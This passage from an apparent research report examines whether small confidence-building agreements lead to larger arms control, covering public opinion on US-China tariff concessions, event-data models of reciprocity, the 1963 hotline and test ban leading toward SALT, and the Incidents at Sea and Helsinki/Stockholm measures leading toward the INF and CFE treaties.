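Respondents judged a rival's half concession almost as harshly as no concession. This is a problem for gradual cooperation, because a cautious rival will often start by giving back less than it received. People were more forgiving of their own side. When the rival had moved first, Americans approved of a $50 billion reply from their government about as much as a $100 billion one. Chinese respondents slightly preferred the smaller reply, though that difference could be chance. Each public may therefore see a partial concession as goodwill when its own government makes it but as bad faith when the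 rival does.

Still, most people approved of making the first concession even when it got nothing in return. Refusing to reciprocate was less popular, particularly in the United States, where 45 per cent approved of refusing a Chinese offer and 72 per cent approved of matching it. Public opinion seems to leave both governments some room to make a first concession.

These answers concern tariffs, and respondents were told that the trade war was costly to both countries. Voters might be less generous about weapons, where a one-sided concession could be dangerous as well as expensive. Even in trade, Yeung and Quek's *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* found that when both countries gain, people want their own to gain more.

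People may also differ in how they return favours. In *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity*, American participants gave more with each exchange, while Singaporeans matched what they had received. When the players took from each other instead, the Singaporeans took more each time and the Americans took back the same amount. If American and Chinese officials behaved like this, the Americans might expect concessions to grow while the Chinese thought an equal return was correct. But Singaporean participants are a poor guide to how Chinese leaders would behave.

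### Treating 1963 as an experiment

"The Kennedy Experiment", a 1967 essay by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, is the best-known attempt to find an example of GRIT between governments. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced a halt to nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and a hotline and a partial test ban followed within months. Etzioni took this as evidence that a series of small gestures could improve relations between the superpowers.

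Etzioni also explained why the improvement stalled that autumn, in passages quoted by the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987). On his account, the gestures ran into trouble because the Soviet Union had begun to reciprocate with initiatives of its own, and Washington had to answer them or spoil the mood. He also cited West German objections, excessive public hopes and the approaching election year. Laboratory players face none of these pressures.

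Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but it is doubtful that he was deliberately following it. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that the president had planned no initiatives beyond the June speech. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, adds that Kennedy's team had consulted the Soviets informally before the speech. Kennedy therefore made the offer with less uncertainty about the Soviet response than Osgood's model assumes.

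Bunn counts 1991 as a second success for the approach. President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American tactical nuclear weapons from abroad without waiting for a treaty, and Moscow made similar cuts. But these steps were large from the start, and the Soviet Union was falling apart. Without a comparison case, we can't tell what the gestures achieved by themselves in either episode. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, might have led to a test ban in 1963 without the gestures.

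### Measuring reciprocity between states

Political scientists have tried to look beyond single episodes by using event data. Coders, or more recently computer programs, go through news reports and record who did what to whom on which day. They sort each event into a category and score it for friendliness or hostility. On Joshua Goldstein's widely used scale, a military attack scores −10 and military aid scores 8.3. Researchers then add up the scores for each week or month to produce, for example, one series for American behaviour towards the Soviet Union and another for Soviet behaviour towards the United States.

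The simplest statistical model looks like this:

US behaviour this month = *a* + *b* × (US behaviour last month) + *c* × (Soviet behaviour last month) + error

The coefficient *b* measures routine, or how far Washington carries on as before, and *c* measures reciprocity. If *c* is 0.2, a Soviet Union that was 10 points friendlier last month makes the United States 2 points friendlier this month, other things equal. If *c* is negative, Washington gets tougher when Moscow gets friendlier and softens when Moscow gets tougher. *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation* (Goldstein and Pevehouse 1997) called this inverse response bullying and looked for both it and reciprocity in weekly data on the Bosnian war.

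Cooperation can fade even when the coefficient is positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2 for both countries, and Moscow makes a single 10-point gesture. The United States becomes 2 points friendlier for two months, but the effect falls to 0.6 points by the sixth month and less than 0.1 after a year. Relations end up almost where they started, even though both governments reciprocated throughout. In this model, a gesture has a permanent effect only if *b* and *c* add up to at least 1.

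*U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1991) applied a more elaborate version to all three powers, which allowed for Washington responding to Beijing as well as to Moscow. It found that each government's behaviour was a fairly stable mix of routine and reciprocity. This supports Osgood's belief that rivals respond to each other, but gives less support to the idea that cooperation builds on itself. If cooperation did build on itself, we might expect governments to become more responsive as they gained experience of each other.

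Governments may also reciprocate only when an act is large enough. Lebovic (2003), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, estimated how much hostility the United States and the Soviet Union would tolerate before they were likely to retaliate. Such tolerance could protect a small agreement from minor incidents. Lebovic's thresholds cover only hostility, but if governments also overlook small friendly acts, a very modest accord might produce no response.

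The most direct evidence on lasting change comes from the Middle East. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) studied 12 pairs of states and other parties. Nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict reciprocated each other's behavior, but reciprocity did not predict whether they would become more cooperative in the long run. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that a pair needed either reciprocity or responsiveness to the United States to increase cooperation, but that these were not enough.

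A change of leader may matter more. Researchers who analysed US–Soviet events from 1948 to 1989 attributed the improvement in relations at the end of the Cold War largely to Mikhail Gorbachev's coming to power. Gorbachev also made unilateral concessions of the kind Osgood recommended, but hostile acts offset their effect in the data. His coming to power may therefore explain both the early gestures and the later treaties.

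It is hard to tell from event data even which government moved first. If Moscow answers a Monday speech by Friday, monthly totals don't show the order of the two acts. Newspapers also miss secret consultations, such as those before Kennedy's speech, so a prearranged exchange can look like a bold initiative and a spontaneous reply.

The scores are also a poor measure of arms control. Goldstein's scale gives every substantive agreement 6.5 points, whether it sets up a telephone line or abolishes a class of missiles. A reciprocity coefficient can show that two governments answered friendly acts with friendly acts, but polite statements could produce that result even if neither government gave up a weapon. To test the building-block theory, researchers would need a record of how much each agreement required the governments to do.

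## The hotline and test ban of 1963 and whether they led to SALT

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Nine years later, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), they limited their long-range missiles for the first time. Few other series of agreements between rivals appear to fit the building-block theory so well.

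| Signed | Agreement | What the parties had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline memorandum | Keep a telegraph link working between Washington and Moscow, and deliver messages promptly to the head of government |
| 5 August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and keep the debris of underground tests inside their own borders |
| 27 January 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the Moon and other celestial bodies |
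| 1 July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Nuclear powers: not pass on nuclear weapons, and pursue disarmament talks. Others: not acquire them, and accept inspections |
| 30 September 1971 | Hotline upgrade | Add satellite circuits |
| 30 September 1971 | Accidents agreement | Guard against accidental launches, and warn each other of dangerous nuclear incidents and some missile tests |
| 26 May 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Build missile defences at no more than two sites each |
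| 26 May 1972 | SALT I interim agreement | Freeze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years |

Both governments presented the 1963 accords as a beginning. In a statement on the hotline, Kennedy (1963) called it "a first step" and hoped that broader measures would follow. The test ban negotiators used much the same phrase in their communiqué (The American Presidency Project). But the two governments wanted different second steps. The Americans hoped to ban underground tests too. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and told Kennedy in a letter that it could open the way from cold war to peaceful coexistence (HistoryCentral), but he never got it. A critic in The New York Review of Books argued that Khrushchev had given up the demand for a complete test ban in return for a temporary change of atmosphere, and that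 this contributed to his downfall.

Some smaller gestures followed, as Osgood might have hoped. Around the new year both governments announced cuts in military spending, and in April 1964 they and Britain announced cuts in production of bomb material. Nobody inspected these cuts. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), in its declassified history of the Johnson years, doubts that Moscow kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors. In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, and early in 1965 the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam. The State Department's Office of the Historian describes relations over much of the next two years as close to a freeze.

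### What the hotline led to

In 1962 the United States proposed a hotline along with advance notice of major military movements, observation posts and exchanges of military missions. In the spring of 1963 the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate about the hotline, but it would accept the other measures only as part of general disarmament, according to ACDA. PNND, a network of legislators who favour nuclear disarmament, dates the idea of a hotline to 1954 and says the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 finally prompted the two countries to set one up.

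The hotline memorandum, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published, required very little of either government. Each maintained the link on its own territory and gave the other four sets of teleprinters.

The hotline probably did not help bring about the test ban, which was signed six weeks after the hotline agreement. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and the line did not open until 30 August 1963, more than three weeks after they signed the treaty. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified records, Burr and Montford (2003) attribute the breakthrough to secret messages between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, followed by Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

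Semyon Tsarapkin, who signed the hotline memorandum for Moscow, had also led the Soviet side in the earlier test ban talks. The only other evidence that the hotline led to the test ban is that it came first. The missile crisis more likely explains both agreements, since it also made the two sides keener on a test ban, as Burr and Montford note.

The 1963 hotline led to an improved one in 1971. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had used the original during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The 1971 upgrade kept the original circuits until satellite ones were ready, and under the accidents agreement of the same day, both governments were to use the link for urgent warnings. The 1971 accords also required more of each government, which now had to report any nuclear accident that could start a war and announce missile tests aimed beyond its borders in the other's direction.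 Washington got a little of what it had proposed in 1962, but neither accord limited any weapons.

The 1971 accords came before SALT I, but they grew out of the SALT negotiations and did not prepare the way for them. The SALT delegations negotiated the accords through special working groups, and Washington and Moscow had already announced the outline of a missile deal on 20 May 1971. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement only a day before SALT I, too late to prepare for it.

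### The test ban and the tests that followed

An earlier attempt to stop nuclear testing had failed. In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended tests while they negotiated a permanent ban. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that the moratorium held for nearly three years, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, according to Burr and Montford.

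Underground tests were the main obstacle to a permanent ban, because instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. In April 1963 the Americans and British asked for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would allow at most three. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet offer. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, then agreed to leave underground tests out of the treaty and do without inspections, "as a first step towards the comprehensive agreement", according to a telegram quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The US Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

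The treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, which Burr and Montford consider a significant success for public health. But it did not slow the arms race:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests up to the treaty | about 330 | about 220 |
| Nuclear tests after the treaty | about 700 | about 490 |
| Land-based long-range missiles, 1963 | more than 400 | about 100 |
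| Limit on their launchers in SALT I, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |

The United States tested about 18 times a year before the 1963 treaty and about 24 times a year afterward, until its last test in 1992. In 1964 most of the non-aligned countries at the disarmament talks in Geneva proposed banning every underground test large enough for seismographs to identify, but Washington did not pursue the proposal. A treaty signed in 1974 capped the size of underground tests. The nuclear powers did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996, 33 years after Harriman's "first step", and it has still not entered into force.

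The limited treaty may even have made a comprehensive one harder to achieve. Public protests against radioactive fallout had prompted the push for a ban, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009). The treaty still allowed underground tests, which produced much less fallout, so it addressed the public's main grievance while weapons development continued. Burr and Montford think it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had also demanded continued testing in return for their support.

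This is consistent with substitution, but a comprehensive ban was probably not achievable in July 1963. Khrushchev had ruled out inspections, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs could have led the Senate to reject a ban on underground tests. Substitution better explains the years after 1963, when governments could have returned to a comprehensive ban but felt less pressure to do so.

### Space weapons and the spread of the bomb

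Outer space is the clearest case in this period of a small accord growing into a firmer one. At the test ban meetings in Moscow, Khrushchev told the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, that an arrangement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit would be useful. Kennedy did not want a formal treaty then, so the two governments declared that they intended to keep such weapons out of orbit, and the UN General Assembly welcomed the declarations in a resolution that October. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 repeated the resolution's wording almost exactly and made it binding.

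In this case, the later negotiators did use the earlier text. But the United States had no plans to put nuclear weapons in space, as ACDA acknowledges, so even the binding version required it to give up little. The American ambassador in Moscow thought the Soviets pursued the treaty, despite Vietnam, because they could not afford an arms race in space. Given these interests, the two countries might well have reached the treaty without the resolution.

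The effect of the test ban on the NPT is harder to judge. The U.S. Mission Geneva's *Milestones in U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (2012) calls the test ban a "precursor", and the NPT's preamble recalls the test ban's promise to seek an end to all tests. The Outer Space Treaty was also of some practical use. When non-nuclear countries objected that NPT amendments might bind them without their consent, American negotiators offered them that treaty's amendment procedure.

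But the superpowers had been trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons since before the test ban. Both supported a UN resolution on the subject in 1961 and began private talks the next year. For a long time the main obstacle was an American plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. In the second half of 1966 the Soviet Union let Washington drop the plan quietly and stopped pressing for an explicit ban on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements. The test ban does not seem to have helped them reach this compromise.

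Concern about a nuclear-armed West Germany may explain both the test ban and the NPT. Trachtenberg (2010), in *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975*, argues that Kennedy's most basic goal was a political settlement in which Washington would keep West Germany from becoming a nuclear power and Moscow would accept the status quo in Central Europe, especially in Berlin. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, explains that the test ban served this purpose because a country that could not test in the atmosphere would find it far harder to build a bomb, and that West Germany agreed to sign partly because the United States promised to keep a large force there. Moscow then saw the NPT as the way to keep Germany non-nuclear, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020).

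If Trachtenberg is right, the test ban was less a cause of the NPT than an earlier step in dealing with the same problem. On his account, it was also a larger agreement than it looked, because West Germany gave up the easiest route to a nuclear weapon and the United States made a lasting commitment to defend West Germany. The test ban is then a poor precedent for agreements that require almost nothing of anyone.

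Concern about China also lay behind both treaties. Kennedy's advisers hoped that a test ban would press Beijing to give up its nuclear programme, or at least isolate it. Harriman reported from Moscow that Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China, because it was a rival for leadership of the world's communist parties. China tested its first bomb anyway, in October 1964. According to Cameron, the superpowers compromised on the NPT in 1966 only after China had tested more weapons and India seemed to be moving towards a bomb of its own.

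### Why missile limits took until 1972

In January 1964, less than six months after the test ban was signed, Johnson proposed that the two sides explore a freeze on the number and type of their strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union made no counter-offer, which suggests that the accords of 1963 had not built enough trust for limits on missiles. Soviet negotiators complained of excessive inspection, and their government was unwilling to accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority, according to ACDA.

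The second objection lost its force as the Soviet Union built more missiles. The number of American land-based missiles stopped growing in 1967, while the Soviet total caught up and then passed it. *Arms Control During Detente* (Sokov, 2019) lists Kennedy's American University speech among several openings that had no lasting impact, and dates détente from 1969, describing it as a response to the changing balance of power. By then a freeze would have confirmed Soviet equality rather than inferiority.

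The new balance gave Washington a motive too. President Richard Nixon wanted to halt the Soviet build-up but had trouble getting money for new weapons, because the Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending. In August 1969 his missile defence programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. These pressures could have produced SALT I even without the 1963 agreements.

Satellites removed much of the difficulty over inspection. The United States had been photographing Soviet territory from space since 1960, and Khrushchev said in 1963 that both sides could now do this. Missile silos are large enough to count from orbit. In January 1967 Johnson wrote to Kosygin proposing a balance of forces "verifiable to the maximum extent possible by our national means". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought these means were good enough, although the Joint Chiefs and the CIA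 had doubts.

The 1972 agreements relied entirely on national technical means, such as satellites, for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's or hide weapons from them. The interim agreement limited launchers but not the warheads on each missile, because satellites could not see the warheads and Washington did not want to limit them anyway. The Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 independently targetable warheads by the time the agreement expired in 1977.

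The test ban may have helped here by setting an example. Its negotiators had avoided the dispute over inspections by banning only the tests that each side could detect for itself, and SALT took a similar approach to missiles. American officials also seem to have had the earlier accords in mind. An options paper published by the Office of the Historian compares a possible ban on missile defences to the agreement on nuclear weapons in space, and suggests that American surveillance might be enough to verify such a ban. In 1967 ACDA warned that building missile defences could endanger the test ban, but the administration decided to build them anyway. The test ban's example would have been of little use without satellites, whose value SALT's negotiators could have seen on their own.

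There is a stronger case that the NPT helped start SALT. Under it, most countries would renounce nuclear weapons while five kept them, and many wanted something in return. Germans, Japanese and Italians were reluctant to accept a permanent treaty without progress on disarmament. In January 1967, Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that curbing the arms race might encourage other countries to join the treaty. In May 1968, Johnson suggested to Kosygin that they announce missile talks during the UN debate on the NPT. They eventually announced the talks on 1 July, the day the treaty opened for signature, as their letters in another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian show.

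The leaders and their advisers discussed this connection as they negotiated, so the evidence for it goes beyond timing. It arose because other governments wanted the superpowers to accept limits of their own, and the superpowers wanted those governments' signatures. Trust between Washington and Moscow had little to do with it.

Still, the NPT explains the offer to talk better than it explains the agreement. Dobrynin had already expressed interest in limiting missiles in December 1966. Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the day before the White House planned to announce a summit, and SALT did not open until November 1969. By then Nixon was president and the Soviet Union was close to parity.

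### Negotiators and their ideas

Many of the same people worked on arms control throughout the period. Andrei Gromyko, who initialled the test ban for Moscow, was still foreign minister in 1972, and Dobrynin was still ambassador in Washington. Raymond Garthoff and Sidney Graybeal, American officials during the Johnson years, later joined the SALT delegation. Its leader, Gerard Smith, had argued within the State Department for a hotline before the missile crisis.

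But none of these people owed their position to the 1963 agreements. Gromyko had been foreign minister since 1957, and ACDA was created in 1961. Much of their experience came from negotiations that had failed. In 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 control posts could detect most tests. Governments never built the network, but the meeting and the test ban talks that followed showed them which kinds of inspection the other side would refuse, which they could have learned without signing an agreement.

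Adler (1992) gives more weight to ideas in *The emergence of cooperation*. Adler argues that an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs about cause and effect, developed the theory of nuclear arms control, which then spread to other countries. Part of this theory was that missile defences are dangerous. If one country builds them, its rival will fear losing the ability to retaliate and will build more missiles to get through.

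Soviet leaders were slow to accept this. In June 1967 Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained it to Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Kosygin was furious and thought it immoral to give up defensive weapons in favour of offensive ones. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty.

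Adler's theory would explain this change, but so would self-interest. American missile defences were technologically more advanced, and limiting them was the main Soviet aim in SALT, as Cameron shows. Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that the Nixon administration pursued the ABM Treaty for military advantage as well as stability.

Even if Adler is right, the experts did not need the hotline or the test ban to bring them together. Scientists from both sides had been meeting since 1957 at the private Pugwash conferences. After the missile crisis, but months before either 1963 accord, Soviet negotiators took up a Pugwash suggestion to place automatic seismic stations on the territory of the nuclear powers.

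## Incidents at Sea and the European notification agreements, 1972–1990

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. Crews aimed guns at passing ships, shone searchlights at each other's bridges and steered across each other's paths. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes near the aircraft carrier *Essex* crashed into the sea, killing its crew. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

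The Incidents at Sea agreement was signed only a day before SALT I, too late to help bring it about, but it has lasted for half a century, long enough to have led to something larger. In 1975 European governments began a separate series of confidence-building measures, which covered military exercises on land. Deep cuts in missiles and tanks followed within 15 years, and this sequence is the strongest case for the building-block theory.

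### Rules for captains and pilots

The naval agreement governs how crews behave but does not limit the size or weapons of the fleets. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ships must not interfere with the other side's formations, and a ship watching another must keep far enough away not to endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Ships manoeuvring close together use recognised signals, and each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

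The Incidents at Sea agreement doesn't set a fixed distance that ships must keep from each other. Chai (2003), in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*, explains that it relies on general principles and good judgement. This suits navies that share customs and vocabulary. Chai, a Taiwanese naval officer, thinks China and Taiwan might need fixed distances in sensitive waters because their navies have less experience of dealing with foreign ships.

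If a captain breaks the rules, the other navy complains through the naval attachés, and officers from both sides discuss the case at an annual review. The accused navy hears of the complaint well before the review, so it has time to investigate. Both delegations can bring photographs, videotapes, charts and logs, and Chai writes that the side at fault usually admits it. The delegates are all sailors or naval aviators, and they meet in private. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs also negotiated the original agreement, in only two nine-day sessions. The US Senate never debated the agreement because it is not a treaty.

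When the Soviet delegation arrived in Washington for the first review in May 1973, its luggage had missed a connection in New York. The American admiral, John Weinel, joked to his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was, as Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie*. The review produced a protocol that banned simulated attacks on merchant ships.

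### Fewer incidents, in bad times as well as good

The best-known figures on incidents come from a 1985 article by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, which Chai cites. The two navies had more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s. The US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, counted only about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983 and credited the agreement with the decline. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) gives the same two numbers but says the decline took only two years.

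These figures can't show how much of the fall the agreement caused. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, point out that incidents had already dropped markedly in late 1968 and 1969, before any agreement, and rose again in 1970. Bogart, reviewing the historian David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* (2017), reports Winkler's longer count as some 250 hostile encounters from 1945 to 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents since. That count is even harder to interpret, because the later total includes incidents with the Chinese navy and crews may have reported more minor incidents once they had somewhere to send complaints.

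The navies' responses to specific complaints are better evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships then obstructed American and Japanese recovery operations. The US Navy protested through the agreement's channel, and the obstruction stopped. Lehman said that earlier Soviet harassment had also ended after American officers raised it at a review, and that the Americans had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

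The agreement also survived the collapse of détente. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the landing ship *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), a Pentagon legal adviser successfully argued against postponement because the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow, where their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan, but they declined the more extravagant entertainment.

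By then the agreement had become the only direct contact between the two militaries, according to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*. Redden and Saunders say the two sides had wanted it mainly because they feared that an incident could escalate, each now had spy ships that the other could harass, and relations were improving. Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021), in *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace*, put more weight on détente and note that the 1972 summit produced a batch of accords. Détente may well explain why the two navies signed when they did. But after it ended, both sides still feared escalation and had spy ships to protect, so the navies had good reasons to comply even though their governments trusted each other less.

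The Incidents at Sea agreement could not resolve disputes over territorial waters. In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two American warships that were challenging Soviet territorial claims in the Black Sea. The two governments addressed the dispute in a separate statement on the law of passage in September 1989.

### What the naval agreement led to

The clearest successor is the Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, which the two countries signed in June 1989. It applied the same approach to armies and air forces, and Chai says the naval agreement was its model. Its text, published by the United Nations (1990), forbids interfering with the other side's command networks in ways that could harm its personnel or equipment, and requires both sides to end any incident peacefully and without threats. The agreement is broader than the 1972 one, but it doesn't limit weapons either.

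Other navies did not copy the original agreement for 14 years. Britain signed its own version with the Soviet Union in July 1986, and West Germany followed in 1988. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted better relations with the West, which probably explains the timing better than the agreement's good record does. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, count 12 NATO members that now have such agreements with Russia. Washington and Beijing later adopted some of the same ideas.

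The Incidents at Sea agreement had nearly two decades of successful reviews but did not lead to naval arms control, which is some evidence against the idea that working CBMs lead to arms control. *Security at Sea* (1990), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, observed that navies were the only forces of East and West left out of arms control efforts at the time. The strategic arms talks did cover missiles on submarines, but no agreement limited the fleets' other ships and weapons. The Soviet Union made many proposals for naval arms control, but the United States generally rejected them because it had the stronger navy and needed the sea to reach its allies, and the successful reviews had not changed those interests.

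### Advance notice of military exercises

A large military exercise can hide preparations for an attack. Warsaw Pact troops held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968 and invaded the country that August. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in August 1975, was meant to make such surprises harder. Governments were to announce any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Inviting foreign observers was voluntary. The Soviet Union conceded very little by agreeing to these terms, and its main aim at Helsinki was to gain acceptance of Europe's post-war borders.

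The Final Act's rule on giving notice of military exercises was weakest when Poland's neighbours most needed it. In September 1981, while the Polish government was struggling with the Solidarity trade union, the Soviet Union held a huge exercise near Poland called Zapad-81. The Soviet notice omitted the number of troops, and the United States accused Moscow of breaking the Final Act.

The 35 states replaced these rules in Stockholm in September 1986:

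| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Threshold | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers | If the host wishes | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km wide along the border | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country |

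The Stockholm agreement also restricted large military exercises. A government could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it had listed the exercise in a calendar by the previous November, and for more than 75,000 troops it had to give notice a year before that. This made it harder to threaten a neighbour by suddenly assembling an army on its border and calling it an exercise.

The first agreement almost certainly influenced the second. The same states made the same measure stricter in the same series of conferences. The Final Act had scheduled a follow-up meeting in Belgrade for 1977, where another was scheduled in Madrid for 1980. The Madrid meeting lasted nearly three years, through the declaration of martial law in Poland, and ended a few days after the Soviet Union shot down KAL 007. The participants agreed that the next set of measures should be binding and verifiable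 and should apply as far east as the Urals.

The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, just after the Soviet Union had walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles in Europe. The talks on strategic weapons and on troops in Central Europe had also stopped, with no date to resume. A regular timetable had kept one East–West negotiation going when the others stopped, which fits the idea that small agreements can make talks routine.

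### Inspectors on Soviet soil

Governments had already accepted on-site inspection in less sensitive places. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which the Soviet Union signed, let each party inspect the others' research stations. The Stockholm agreement was the first to require the Soviet Union to accept other countries' inspections of military activity on its territory.

Under the Stockholm rules, a government that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours. The inspectors then had 48 hours to do their work. In August 1986 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, announced in Stockholm that Moscow would accept inspections. A year later, four Americans inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

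In December 1987 Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The inspections went much further than those agreed at Stockholm. Inspectors counted missiles at each side's declared bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and visited at short notice. Each country could also keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

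By the time of the visit to Minsk, the two governments were already negotiating the INF Treaty in detail, at separate talks in Geneva that dated from 1981. That makes the visit hard to treat as a small trial before the treaty's much larger commitments, although it did resemble the later inspections, as Rauch and Watson's model of trial orders would recommend. The Stockholm precedent may have made inspection easier to defend within the Soviet military, but Reagan had proposed the treaty's main idea, abolishing intermediate-range missiles, in 1981, five years before Stockholm.

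The link from the INF Treaty to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) is stronger. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, about a third of what the Warsaw Pact had declared in 1989. The treaty also limited artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It followed the INF Treaty in combining detailed exchanges of data with inspections of declared sites. The US agency set up in 1988 to carry out INF inspections later carried out CFE inspections too.

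CFE took its geographic area and diplomatic setting from the Helsinki series. The 22 states agreed on their negotiating mandate in January 1989, alongside another follow-up meeting in Vienna. Two days before the CFE treaty was signed, all 34 states in the Helsinki process (35 before German reunification) adopted the Vienna Document. It added yearly exchanges of information about armed forces and a procedure for questioning a neighbour about unusual military activity.

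### How much Gorbachev explains

Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and approved every Soviet concession from Stockholm to CFE. The Soviet economy was struggling to support the armed forces, and he thought the country could be safe with fewer weapons. The Stockholm conference had made little progress before he took office. In January 1986 he accepted on-site inspection in principle as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. That summer, before Akhromeyev's announcement, he let American scientists set up earthquake monitors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Inspection at Stockholm therefore looks more like an early result of his new policy than its source.

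The INF Treaty is the best evidence that Gorbachev could have reached a major agreement without years of confidence-building measures on the same subject. No series of smaller agreements had prepared for it, and earlier talks on intermediate-range missiles had ended in a Soviet walkout. Gorbachev still signed it less than three years after taking office, and it required deeper concessions than the Stockholm agreement did.

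The talks on troops in Central Europe, however, may be some evidence that it is better to start small. They began in 1973 and aimed directly at large cuts, but ended in 1989 without an agreement after long disputes about how many troops the Warsaw Pact had. Over the same period, the Helsinki series started with modest notices of exercises and led to binding inspections. The comparison is limited because the two sets of talks had different aims, and the Helsinki series did not produce cuts in weapons during those years either.

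In December 1988, three months before the CFE talks opened, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would reduce its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. During 1989 most of the communist governments in Eastern Europe fell, and several of the new governments wanted Soviet troops to leave altogether. The CFE Treaty of November 1990 partly put into law a withdrawal that had already begun.

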